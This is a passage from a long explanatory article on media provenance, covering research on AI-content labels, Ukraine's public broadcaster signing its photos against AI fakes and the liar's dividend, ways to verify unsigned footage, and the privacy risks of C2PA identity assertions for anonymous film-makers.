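There is much more research on labels that identify AI content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and EU. Each post paired a human-made or AI-generated image with a true or false claim, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, one saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

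The labels helped participants reject false claims illustrated with AI images, the case that lawmakers worry about most. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But the labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. A real photo with a false caption, like the meteor picture, is a common kind of misinformation, and AI labels may make it more convincing. The labels did not measurably increase belief in true claims with human-made images.

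Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones. Their average score on d′, a measure of this ability that is zero for guessing and rises as judgments improve, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Höltervennhoff and colleagues call the underlying problem overreliance, because people used the label as a shortcut to decide whether the claim was true. Three quarters of the people who had seen the labels still wanted them on real platforms.

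Other studies have found less spillover. Altay and Gilardi labeled headlines rather than images and saw no increase in belief in unlabeled headlines, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, tested labels and other tools on a simulated platform. Its *Helping users to assess content online technical paper* reports that none of them significantly reduced trust in true information. Ofcom cautions that its results depend heavily on the posts it chose and could differ for AI-generated falsehoods.

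Most of these researchers recruited volunteers from online panels, who may be unusually comfortable with technology. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) used a better sample in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, drawing 3,861 British adults at random from postal addresses. Participants read an article about universal basic income on a page that resembled BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

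The statement lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and people's interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Unfamiliarity with generative AI may therefore partly explain the drop, which could have shrunk since Wang and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2024.

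A more detailed disclosure might help people judge the record and the picture separately. LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, tested a feed in which people who post pictures can state which AI techniques they used, where in the picture and why. Fifteen viewers rated nine posts about the conflict between the US and Iran. In 26 of the 135 ratings, given by ten of the 15 viewers, the viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the picture's authenticity. For an AI image of a world leader, comfort with the disclosure averaged 3.53 out of 5, and trust in the picture averaged 1.73.

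These viewers seem to have avoided the confusion that Feng and colleagues found, perhaps because the disclosures explained what had happened to the picture instead of summing it up in a colored icon. With only 15 people, it would be unwise to conclude much more. LeeYouk and Karahalios also asked 15 creators to write disclosures for the same three images. The creators described the images quite differently, and their choices show that an honest person could easily sign a misleading record by accident. For an entirely AI-generated image of an airstrike, nine chose "scene simulation", two chose "visual enhancement" and one chose "audio cleanup".

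Results about AI labels don't apply directly to credentials on genuine media. Part of an AI label's effect probably comes from people's dislike or distrust of AI, which a camera credential wouldn't provoke, so we can't use its size to predict how much trust a credential would earn. In addition, participants in Wang and colleagues' study judged an article rather than a photograph.

Missing AI labels are even harder to compare with missing camera credentials. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that false claims became more believable when a human-made picture had no AI label. If a missing camera credential has an effect, it should make true claims less believable. Their participants also knew that the platform labeled AI images, and they saw labels on about half the posts, so they had reason to draw conclusions from a missing label. Outside the experiment, almost no news photo on the web has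 a credential, so people may not notice that one is missing.

Viewers probably also treat a statement about a picture's origin as a judgment of its truth when it comes from a provenance record, since Feng and colleagues observed this.

### Whether anyone notices

A label can't change what people believe if they never see it. Some of Feng and colleagues' participants said they would have missed the icon without the illustrated guide, and others complained that it covered the picture. Pennycook and colleagues suspected that many people had overlooked or misunderstood Facebook's tag. The effects were larger in their second experiment, which used a red stamp and explained it in advance, but that experiment also differed in measuring sharing instead of belief.

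Mitrevska and colleagues measured attention more directly by recording the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. Some faces were labeled "Made with AI", some were labeled "Made by a human", and some had no label. People took more but shorter glances at labeled faces, and the labels produced a stronger brain response associated with early attention. When a label was wrong, a later response associated with re-evaluation was also stronger than for an unlabeled face. The labels did not change the response associated with emotion.

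"Made by a human" is the closest label in these experiments to a mark of authenticity on an individual picture. But participants in the laboratory saw little on the screen except a face and a label, so they were much more likely to notice the label than somebody scrolling through a feed. The study also didn't establish whether the label makes people believe what a picture shows.

Some people have trouble accessing provenance indicators. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) examines how sighted and blind people find and use them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarize interviews in which visually impaired participants struggled with visual cues meant to identify AI content, especially when the cues were poorly or inconsistently designed.

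Viewers often have no label to notice. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded AI content with standard provenance signals. Only 61% of the uploads received a label, so a viewer who relied on labels would have missed the other 39%.

People also have to open a credential to see most of what it contains. Feng and colleagues explained the panel to participants beforehand, Trattner and colleagues printed the details under the photo, and LeeYouk and Karahalios gave viewers a checklist that included opening the record. These are sensible ways to study how people use provenance information, but they can't show how many would look for it unprompted. A publisher could find out by counting how many readers see the icon on its site and how many open the credential.

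YouTube's "Captured with a camera" label raises the same problem, because it appears in the video's description and not on the video. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention it as a promising way to certify authentic content. They cite Pfänder and Altay's review of 67 papers, which found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. If so, raising belief in genuine videos could do more good than adding more warnings to fake ones. No published experiment appears to have tested YouTube's label, so its effect on belief in videos that have it, and in genuine videos that don't, is unknown.

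### What people share

People can doubt a picture and share it anyway, perhaps because it is funny or supports their side. LeeYouk and Karahalios describe an experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels about AI origin reduced belief in misleading posts but had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Labels warning that a post could mislead were better at discouraging sharing. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Gamage and colleagues tested ten AI label designs and found that all of them convinced people that AI had made or edited the content, but none changed how much people engaged with it.

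Warnings about falsehood can have a much larger effect. In Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment, a "FALSE" stamp cut the share of false headlines that people would consider sharing from 29.8% to 16.1%. The implied truth effect was also larger for sharing than for belief. When only "FALSE" stamps were used, people would consider sharing 36.2% of the false headlines that had no stamp.

A credential is more like a label about origin than a warning about falsehood, so it may do little to stop people from sharing a fabricated picture, even if they read and believe the credential. LeeYouk and Karahalios asked viewers about sharing, which Feng and colleagues and Trattner and colleagues did not. Their 15 viewers rated their likelihood of sharing at 3.40 out of 5 for an image made without AI and 1.33 for a fully AI-generated one. However, the two images showed different things, so the disclosure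 may not have caused the difference.

All these figures describe what people said they would do. Pennycook and colleagues defend the method by citing Mosleh and colleagues, who found that the headlines people say they would share are largely the ones that Twitter users did share. That supports using such answers to compare headlines. It doesn't establish that a label would reduce real sharing as much as it reduces stated intentions, particularly when participants have just read an explanation of the label and platform users may not have read one.

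## Ukraine's public broadcaster: real footage called fake

In a war, unlike in the experiments on labels, somebody is usually insisting that a genuine picture is fake. Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, introduced signed photographs in 2026, and two of its managers were listed as speakers at a meeting in Tokyo on 13 October, according to ABU's *Media Provenance Summit Tokyo 2026* (2026), the host's page for the event. Kodera (小寺, 2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, an account of the meeting, writes that people once expected signatures to help them see through disinformation, but that the task has turned out to be working out how to sign what is real.

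### What Suspilne faces and what it decided to sign

In June 2026 Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, warned of a Russian campaign to discredit the Ukrainian army with AI-generated videos. New accounts on TikTok, YouTube and other networks were spreading them, according to LB.ua's *ЦПД* (2026). In July, Taiwan's news agency CNA reported in *AI造假戰爭影片逼真 俄羅斯藉此動搖烏克蘭士氣* (2026) that such videos were becoming more realistic. Specialists in recognizing AI images told CNA that the aim was to make Ukrainian troops look demoralized and the front chaotic, and so change how Ukrainians and their allies see the war.

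Signing helps Suspilne defend its real footage, but it doesn't directly affect these videos. A new TikTok account doesn't pretend to be Suspilne, so viewers learn nothing from the lack of a Suspilne credential on its videos. But someone who has seen twenty convincing fakes of weeping soldiers has some reason to doubt the next clip from the front, even if a Suspilne crew filmed it, and a Russian spokesperson can encourage that doubt by calling the clip another fake. If the clip has a valid signature, Suspilne can at least prove that it released the footage and that nobody has altered it since.

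Signing also helps against impostors. In April 2022 a fake report with the BBC's logo blamed Ukraine for a missile attack that killed 57 people at a railway station. "The only thing we could do was tweet denials," the BBC's Laura Ellis told IBC, a broadcasting trade organization. Quinn (2025), IPTC's managing director, makes the general case for publishers in a slide headed "Proving what's real is easier than detecting what's fake."

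Suspilne decided to sign its own material, starting with a test version for photos on its website and adding audio and video later. Readers click a "cr" mark to see where a picture came from and what was changed. The manifest includes an identity assertion naming Suspilne as the publisher, so viewers can hold the broadcaster responsible without knowing who held the camera. Suspilne's Viktoriia Murovana announced that its original content, including children's programs and archives, could now "be quickly distinguished from synthetic content," but that claim goes beyond what a photo test with two signing cameras can support.

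Video will be harder. Kodera reports that Sony released the first camcorder with C2PA support in 2025, but that specialized news-editing programs still can't handle signed video. A station's servers and encoders need C2PA support too. Kodera's tasks for broadcasters include auditing what their content management systems keep, demanding C2PA support from equipment suppliers, and measuring how many credentials survive production. Whether credentials survive matters particularly to Suspilne, because much of its footage reaches viewers through other broadcasters. Its contributions to the Eurovision News Exchange, which public broadcasters use to share footage, were more than three and a half times as large in 2025 as in 2022, according to EBU's *Suspilne at Four Years of War* (2026). If a foreign station's software drops the manifest, that station's viewers will see an unsigned clip.

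### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes*, an article posted in 2018 and published in the California Law Review in 2019, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described two ways in which fake video helps liars. Someone accused of wrongdoing can make a fake that seems to clear them, though an expert may expose it. Or they can call the real recording a fake. Chesney and Citron called the benefit of this second method the liar's dividend, and argued that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. A warning that any video might be fake is true and useful, but it also makes a guilty person's denial more plausible.

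People were calling real footage fake before generative AI existed. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that about fifteen years ago, such claims about footage from Syria and elsewhere led the human rights organization WITNESS and the Guardian Project to build tools for recording trustworthy images. They argued that every camera should have a mode for this. WITNESS (2026) now calls the dismissal of real atrocity footage a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents.

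John Twomey and colleagues collected 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. They reported in PLOS ONE in 2023 that much of the misinformation in these tweets consisted of people calling real media deepfakes. A study of tweets that mention deepfakes will find many such accusations, so it can't show how common they were among all tweets about the war. But people were already calling genuine footage deepfakes before convincing AI video was easy to make.

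Sometimes people doubt genuine media even though nobody has lied about it. Poynter, an American journalism institute, gives the example of a photo of Nicolás Maduro on Truth Social that was hard to believe because AI had altered earlier posts. Doubting it was quite reasonable. If a source has published fakes before, its unsigned pictures deserve less trust, including the genuine ones.

### Testing whether denial works

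Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in the American Political Science Review in 2024. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. The researchers compared this group's support for the politician with that of participants who read a different response or none.

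The researchers tested denials that appealed to uncertainty, by claiming that nobody can tell what is true any more, and denials that appealed to loyalty, by presenting the story as an attack from the politician's opponents. Both raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, including among supporters of the other party, and they worked better than an apology or silence. Denial was largely ineffective when participants saw video of the scandal. The false claims didn't reduce general trust in the media.

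The video result is reassuring, but it probably applies less well today. All five experiments took place before the realistic video generators of the past two years. Participants who were not swayed by a denial may have thought, correctly, that such a video would be difficult to fake, and they would have less reason to think so now. The researchers also measured support for American politicians, and viewers deciding whether an army shelled a hospital may respond differently.

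John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested the other half of Chesney and Citron's argument, that educating the public helps liars. In two online experiments, published in 2022, they warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings didn't help people identify manipulated videos, but did make them more likely to think that whatever they had watched was fake, even when it was real. So a general warning can make people doubt real evidence before a liar calls it fake, even when that evidence is video.

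### Whether signing shrinks the dividend or moves it

Schiff and colleagues' comparison suggests that denial fails when the evidence is hard to fake, so a signature might restore some of video's lost credibility. A politician who calls a signed clip AI-generated also takes a bigger risk, because a reporter can check the signature in under a minute. These are predictions, since nobody in those experiments saw a signed clip. A liar could still respond that forgers have obtained valid signatures from Nikon and Google cameras.

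For unsigned footage, signing may make things worse. Once viewers are used to signatures, a liar can ask why this clip hasn't got one.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects compare. Suppose there are 100 genuine videos of misconduct, and denial succeeds against 30 of them. Then 40 of the 100 carry signatures, and denial succeeds against only four of those. If it still works on 30% of the 60 unsigned videos, it succeeds against 22 in total, and the dividend has shrunk. If it now works on 40% of the unsigned videos, the total is 28. Liars still do slightly worse than before, but a witness with an unsigned video is more likely to lose. If denial works on more than about 43% of the unsigned videos, liars do better than they did before signatures.

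Viewers who reason correctly shouldn't raise the figure that much. If 40% of genuine videos have a credential and no fabricated ones do, a missing credential should raise a viewer's suspicion of fabrication from 10% to about 16%. But people already seem to trust headlines less when they lack a stamp that others have, and a liar will encourage them to treat videos the same way.

Suspilne's crews can sign what they film after an attack, but often only a bystander films the attack itself. As signing makes broadcasters' footage harder to dismiss as fake, false claims of fakery will probably shift to footage from bystanders, who have more to fear from giving their names. Building signing into every phone, as WITNESS and the Guardian Project wanted, would reduce this shift.

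### Denials that a signature cannot answer

Even a perfect provenance signature would not have refuted one of the best-known denials of the war. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, a Ukrainian journalist named the work of Evgeniy Maloletka and Mstyslav Chernov in Mariupol as a favorite answer to Russian propaganda. The two were working there for the Associated Press when a Russian airstrike hit a maternity hospital on 9 March 2022. Russia's embassy in London claimed that a pregnant woman in their pictures, the blogger Marianna Vyshemirsky, was an actress in make-up. The embassy didn't dispute that a camera had taken the photographs, so a signature proving this would not have answered its claim. The journalists found Vyshemirsky in another hospital, where she had given birth.

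The following month, Russia's defense ministry said that footage of bodies on a street in Bucha was a staged "provocation" filmed after its troops had left on 30 March. A signed and time-stamped video from 2 April would have been consistent with that claim. The New York Times compared the footage with satellite images and found that bodies had been lying in the same places since 11 March, when Russian forces held the town.

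Today the easier accusation is that AI generated all of the footage, and a camera's signature answers that accusation well. A broadcaster still needs reporters who can answer the other accusations.

### Establishing a clip that nobody signed

Investigators relied on other evidence long before Content Credentials existed, and they still have to for most footage. Each kind has its own weakness.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can fail |
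|---|---|---|
| The original file | It has more detail than a repost, and the phone may hold other shots from the same minutes. | Anyone can rewrite the Exif data. |
| The witness | They can explain where they stood and film the same spot again. | They may lie, be too frightened to talk, or be dead. |
| Location | Buildings, signs and hills match maps and satellite images. | An AI generator can reproduce a real street. |
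| Weather and shadows | Conditions fit the claimed date and time. | Many days have the same weather, and a careful forger can look it up. |
| Other cameras | Separate recordings show the same event from different positions. | One forger may have made them all. |
| Earliest known copies | The clip is at least as old as its first upload. | The first copy may have circulated in a private chat. |

A better copy of a video can be enough to settle an argument about it. Some people claimed to see a corpse move its arm in the Bucha video, which was filmed from a moving car. The BBC's fact-checkers slowed the video down and concluded that the movement was a water droplet or speck of dirt on the windshield. That would have been much harder to see in a small, compressed repost.

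Shadows can rule out dates when a clip might have been filmed. Suppose a clip from Kyiv shows a post 3 meters high casting a 4-meter shadow on flat ground. The tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon is 3/4, so the angle is about 37 degrees. At Kyiv's latitude, the sun climbs that high only between the middle of March and the end of September. In mid-January, the post's shadow is never shorter than about 9 meters, so anyone who dismisses the clip as old footage from January is wrong. The direction of the shadow also helps to fix the time of day.

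Investigators can also work out the earliest and latest dates a clip could have been filmed. If a building in the clip has damage from a missile strike on 3 May, and the first known upload was on 5 May, somebody filmed the clip between those dates.

No single check proves much, so investigators combine them. Suppose a viewer initially puts the chance that a clip is fabricated at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Matching streets and shadows are, say, five times as likely if the clip is genuine, which brings the odds to 1 to 45. A second recording from an unconnected witness is, say, 20 times as likely if the event happened, which brings the odds to 1 to 900, or about a 0.1% chance of fabrication. This result depends heavily on the witnesses being unconnected, because a second recording made by the same person would add almost nothing.

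AI has weakened some of this evidence since 2022. A forger who gives a generator photographs of a real street may get the buildings right without much effort, and could also generate a second camera angle.

Investigators will probably have to rely less on what appears inside the frame and more on people, physical traces and satellite images, which take longer to check.

### What the checks cost and who can pay

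Anyone can call real footage fake in one sentence. A viewer can check a signature in seconds for free, but checking an unsigned clip can take a skilled team hours or days. If each clip takes three people four hours, a newsroom that receives 50 clips a day would need 75 full-time staff to check them all. The BBC and The New York Times have specialist teams and still have to choose which clips to check. A local paper may have nobody who can do the work.

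Outside help with verification can be slow. According to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025), WITNESS runs a rapid response force that helps journalists and human rights defenders verify disputed media, including real content that looks fake. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dismissed two embarrassing audio recordings as fabricated. The news site Rest of World took them to the force, whose experts judged the second recording authentic but could not determine whether the first was, because it was short and noisy. The findings appeared in July, more than two months after the recordings, and by then Thiagarajan had lost the finance post.

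Signing requires spending up front, and Suspilne had a lot of help with it. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for the two cameras and for subscriptions to services that transfer and process the photos, with support from the British Foreign Office, according to CEETV's *BBC* (2026). SSL.com gave Suspilne its certificates for free, and a mentor from the Content Authenticity Initiative provided engineering support. A Russian spokesperson could cite the British funding as a reason to distrust the photos. The funding doesn't affect whether the signatures are valid, though it might affect whether a hostile audience cares that they are.

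Broadcasters without such partners will find it harder to do the same. BBC Media Action raised the problem at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, in the session *Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2PA Technology* (2025). The listed speakers included Suspilne's chief executive and the editor of The Chanzo, a Tanzanian news outlet. Grants can buy cameras for a newsroom, but not for everyone who might witness an attack.

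Newsrooms can share some of the work of checking witnesses' footage. BBC News Labs points out that the signed records of journalists' checks in the BBC's trial can stay attached to a picture when somebody shares it elsewhere. A BBC team could then check a bystander's video once, and a small paper could rely on the result if it trusts the BBC and the credential is still attached.

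## A film-maker's anonymous clip: how credentials can name their author

Suspilne wants its name on its footage, but many people who film wrongdoing want viewers to believe their footage without learning who shot it. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which the human rights group WITNESS launched in July 2026, uses seven fictional scenarios to show how Content Credentials could identify such people. WITNESS describes the report as grounded in reality and had about thirty experts review it.

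### The clip with a name in it

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) reprints a scenario in which a documentary film-maker uses C2PA-enabled software because her foreign distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed the software, and by default it attaches these details to every file she exports. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel, but she has never opened it.

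Late in production, she happens to film managers confronting workers who are organizing without official recognition. She exports the clip and sends it to a press freedom organization abroad, intending to stay anonymous, but the file contains her name.

The manifest is valid and accurate, and nobody has attacked anything. Opening it might not have helped the film-maker much, because editing twelve clips into one video can produce a manifest almost 100 pages long, according to Avid (2025), which makes editing software for film and television.

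Adobe's Premiere already lets people choose to add their identity to the files they export, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Verified Video*. For the scenario to happen, a company would have to add it by default. C2PA warns in its harms document for version 2.0 of its standard that software may add sensitive information to manifests automatically. It publishes guidance on getting the user's consent first, but concedes that products may hide the feature, intentionally or not.

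Metadata older than Content Credentials has exposed real people. In December 2012 the magazine Vice posted a phone photo of the software entrepreneur John McAfee, who was hiding from the police in Belize, and the GPS reading in its Exif data placed him in Guatemala. Earlier that year the FBI used the coordinates in another phone photo to help identify Higinio Ochoa, a hacker who had posted it to taunt the police. Neither man was a journalist protecting a source, but both cases show that a file can be published without anyone checking its metadata, even when someone is trying to hide. The metadata gave only a location, so in Ochoa's case investigators still had to connect it to a person, a step that an identity assertion would have made unnecessary.

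### How C2PA removed people and another group brought them back

Early versions of the standard let software sign "on behalf of" a person or an organization. They also let people sign anonymously or under a pseudonym, and C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* lists this option among the protections for personal information. Version 2.0, in January 2024, removed identified people from the core standard, and since then only hardware or software has been able to sign a claim.

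The change improved privacy but disadvantaged some of the people it protected. C2PA acknowledges in its harms document that individuals and small organizations may find it harder to sign their own work as a result.

Demand for names continued, so a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), wrote the identity assertion. According to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Identity Assertions and the Privacy Risks of Content Credentials*, the assertion can link a file to a checked identity document, a social media profile, a professional affiliation, a website or a cryptocurrency wallet. C2PA's core standard therefore identifies no people itself, but a file made with it may contain somebody's legal name.

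An organization can sign an identity assertion with its own certificate. Most individuals don't have one, so a service called an identity claims aggregator vouches for them. If the film-maker had signed up with an aggregator, she would first have proved who she is, perhaps by logging in to her LinkedIn account through the service or by showing her passport to a company that checks documents. The aggregator would have kept a record of what she proved.

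When she exports a clip, the editing program hashes the video and prepares its other assertions as usual. It sends the aggregator the hashes of the assertions she is putting her name to. These must include the hard binding, a₁, which ties the record to this exact file. The aggregator signs a statement joining those hashes to her verified identities, and the program stores the statement in the manifest. In the notation used earlier:

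- the identity assertion i contains Sign(aggregator's private key, [her verified identities, H(a₁), …]);
- the claim c contains H(i) as well as H(a₁) and the rest.

If somebody copies the film-maker's identity assertion into another video's manifest, the hashes won't match, so nobody can use it to put her name on a video she never signed. But the assertion doesn't prove that she shot the video. A thief with a verified account could also sign a stolen photo, and the photographer would need an earlier time-stamp or other evidence to show who had it first.

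The name in a credential is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Tim Bray, a software developer, traced the name in his own credential from Adobe to LinkedIn, then to the identity company Clear, and finally to a government ID. In WITNESS's scenario, the film-maker only typed her name into a form, so a court might want more proof. But an employer looking for the source of a leak needs only a lead, and anyone who receives the file can read the name because nothing in the manifest is encrypted by default.

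### Exposure without a name

Switching off the identity setting would have kept the film-maker's name out of the manifest, but her certificate might still have made her traceable. Every certificate has a serial number and a public key, and two files signed with the same certificate came from the same signer. If she has ever put her name on a film signed with that certificate, anyone can match that film to the anonymous clip.

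Google's one-use keys on the Pixel 10 prevent such matching, but Paquin (2026) points out in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that the authority that issued a certificate can always recognize it. A court or a government could order the authority to say which device received it. Cryptographers have designed signatures that hide the device even from the issuer, but C2PA's current specification does not fully support them.

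The name of the software used can be enough to identify an anonymous author. In another of WITNESS's scenarios, a human rights organization documents war crimes and keeps its name out of the footage. In safer countries, it uses the same unusual tool and signs its work openly. A hostile government that already knows the organization works in the war zone searches an index of published manifests, finds the tool listed for both the anonymous and the signed work, and can link the footage to the organization.

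A tool's name reveals less about who made a clip when more people use the tool. If 30,000 people in the region use the same camera app, an investigator learns almost nothing from its name. If only three organizations there use the tool, an investigator who picks one at random has a one-in-three chance of being right, even without other evidence. Wider adoption of credentials would make people harder to identify this way, provided they use common tools.

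Several files together can also identify a person when no single file would. In a city of a million people, if about one in 200 is near a given spot at a given time, a photo with an accurate place and time leaves 5,000 possible photographers. If a shared certificate links that photo to two more from unrelated places, only about one person in eight million would have been near all three by chance, so the photographer is probably the only match in the city.

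The investigator would still need a record of where people were, but data brokers sell such records. Nicolas Baudoux, a journalist at the Belgian newspaper L'Echo, got phone locations free from an American broker, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026). The data covered only two weeks of 2025, but L'Echo could still identify people from it, including one of Baudoux's colleagues. These locations came from mobile devices, not photo metadata, but an investigator would want to compare the metadata with records like these.

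C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment*, a table of possible harms, lists the danger that someone will combine C2PA data with other sources to target people. It rates this harm high on four of five measures and moderate on the fifth.

### The record left by signing and checking

The film-maker's program may contact outside services while it signs. A time-stamping authority receives a hash of the signature, and an aggregator receives the hashes that will be linked to her name. Neither receives the video. But if the clip later appears with its manifest, anyone who has the aggregator's logs can match the hashes to her account, even if somebody has removed her name.

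Viewers can leave records too. A tool that queries an online service about a certificate, or looks up a stored manifest, may reveal the viewer's IP address, approximate location and interest in a particular file. Techdirt quotes WITNESS's objection that C2PA's specifications give viewers no way to consent or opt out. The intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk describes a scenario in the report in which a person loses a job opportunity for verifying content the government disliked.

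Checking for revoked certificates every time, which seemed the obvious lesson of the Nikon affair, also leaves records, unless C2PA allows the downloaded lists that Golaszewski and colleagues prefer. A social platform could instead check each file once on its own servers and show everyone the result, since it already knows what its users look at.

### What redaction can remove

C2PA allows sensitive details in a manifest to be redacted. A program that edits a file can delete an assertion from an earlier manifest and record the deletion in its new claim. The old signature stays valid because it covers a list of the assertions' hashes, not the assertions themselves.

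This means the deleted assertion's hash is still there. Someone who suspects the assertion contained "Kyiv" could hash a likely version and compare the two hashes. C2PA lets programs mix random data into an assertion to prevent such guessing, so this is a problem only if the program hasn't done so.

Redaction has other limits that are harder to get around. The World Privacy Forum notes that programs can redact only some types of assertion. They can't redact the hard binding, for instance, without breaking the link between the record and the file. Redaction also doesn't remove the signer's certificate, which is part of the signature, and it changes only the copy being edited. C2PA's harms document warns that if a watermark or fingerprint leads to a database holding an earlier manifest, people may still find the deleted information.

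The film-maker has several ways to prepare her clip, and each leaves something behind.

| What she does | What others can still learn |
|---|---|
| Switches off the identity setting | The software, the certificate, and any revealing details in other assertions |
| Redacts the identity assertion | All of the above, and the fact that someone removed an identity assertion |
| Deletes the whole manifest | Nothing from the manifest, unless a watermark or fingerprint leads to a stored copy |
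| Asks the press freedom organization to strip the file and sign it again | The public sees the organization's name, but the organization has whatever she sent |

Deleting the manifest is the safest thing she can do alone, but it leaves an unsigned clip that the managers can call a fake. If the organization signs the clip again, someone the public can identify vouches for it. She then has to trust the organization to keep her identity secret and resist a court order. Paquin imagines a news agency that would rather not be able to identify its own photographer, because nobody can force it to reveal a name it doesn't know. To get that protection, she should remove her name before she sends the file.

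### WITNESS's pathways to harm and the limits it wants

WITNESS groups the dangers into three pathways: regulatory misuse, architectural capture and implementation failures. The film-maker's story is mainly an implementation failure, since better software would have prevented it. Architectural capture would cover a company or government gaining control of shared parts of the system, such as trust lists or manifest databases.

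WITNESS uses "regulatory misuse" to mean, for example, a government requiring identity assertions or connecting credentials to a national identity system. It considers a well-meaning regulator the more likely danger in the near term, because someone who requires C2PA credentials without understanding them could do the same damage as someone who intends it. Techdirt's Mike Masnick goes further, arguing that once marking AI content is compulsory, adding identity requirements becomes trivial and so "close to inevitable." Adding them would be technically easy because the work is already done, but whether governments will do so is a political question, and a law can require a statement that AI made a picture without requiring anyone's name.

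WITNESS's report proposes red lines to settle now, before the harm occurs. Its comments on the EU's draft code of practice for marking AI content show where it would draw one of them. WITNESS (2026) separates system provenance data, which covers tools, models, operations and their sequence, from data that leads back to a person. It wants the system data to be mandatory and would allow exceptions only for personal information. In an essay for Tech Policy Press, two of its staff put the principle more broadly. A framework for authenticity should protect information about how content was made without revealing who made it, and should not demand extra proof from those who would find it hardest to provide, write Castellanos and Santos (2026), in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*

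WITNESS still supports provenance. In its response to the new rules, it says it has consistently argued that the EU should make provenance mandatory, and it criticizes the final code for requiring only a bare "made by AI" flag.

Separating system data from personal data would have protected the film-maker, whose name is plainly personal, but not the organization in the war zone. The name of a tool gave that organization away, and WITNESS wants disclosure of tools to be mandatory. Naming an AI image generator with millions of users reveals little about who used it. But when specialized software has only a few dozen users in a region, its name should probably count as personal data too.

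C2PA's harms document discusses many of the same issues, partly because WITNESS is a member of C2PA and its consultations contributed to the document. C2PA accepts that states might misuse the system for surveillance, including by passing laws. It also warns of a danger that better software can't fix. If judges and juries get used to verified footage, they may ask witnesses to authenticate their recordings more often, which raises the document's question, "Who will take the stand?" A film-maker could therefore have to give her name in court even if she had kept it out of every file.

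### The case for a name

Many people, by contrast, want their names on their work and keep losing them. Most of the news images in IPTC's crawl lacked even a credit or copyright line. A photographer whose name disappears may lose a fee, the next commission, and an easy way to answer someone who calls the picture AI-generated. Camera Bits, which makes a program that many press photographers use to sort and caption their pictures, is adding support for credentials, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026). The photographer Nick Didlick hopes it will preserve a valid record from the camera to the finished picture. A signed name serves this purpose much better than a typed one because nobody can change it without detection, although people can still delete it.

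A credential is valuable to a publisher mostly because it names the publisher. Quinn (2025), in *C2PA and Media Provenance updates*, describes publishers as "constantly fighting against being misrepresented." If a clip carries a broadcaster's logo, viewers need to know whether the broadcaster signed it. Learning only that an approved program signed it helps them very little, because an impostor could use the same program. Governments have the same need, and in October 2026 the British government announced a trial of C2PA's Content Credentials on some of its own material. Institutions like these give up no privacy by signing, because they want to be identified.

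People whose faces or voices appear in fakes also have a claim. Castellanos and Santos suggest that a right to reality might cover protection from impersonation as well as having authentic testimony believed. Signing every video may protect a politician, but it does little for a teenager whose classmates have made a fake video of her, because nobody expects a teenager to sign her videos. She needs the name of whoever made the fake, and a forger won't volunteer it. This is the strongest reason to want more than optional identification, and it is a reason to want it from everyone.

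Even the managers in the film-maker's clip have an interest in knowing where it came from. If she had cut out the workers' threats and kept only the managers' replies, the managers would deserve somebody who could answer for the edit, and an anonymous clip gives them nobody. If a press freedom organization checks the full recording and publishes the clip under its own name, they can complain to it or sue it without exposing her. That seems a good compromise for footage that an organization is willing to take on, but it does nothing about the anonymous fake of the teenager.

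### Whether identity stays optional

C2PA describes its standard as opt-in, and using an identity assertion is a further choice. In interviews for WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019), early developers of such tools said they wanted a system in which people could choose to add more signals to their media, and viewers wouldn't refuse to trust those who didn't.

The film-maker had these choices only in theory, because her distributors required software with credentials and declining would have meant losing the film's release abroad. Their requirement was reasonable, since a distributor may need to show where a film came from and whether AI made any of it. But the software's default settings put her name on every file she exported, and nothing in the scenario suggests that the distributors asked for that.

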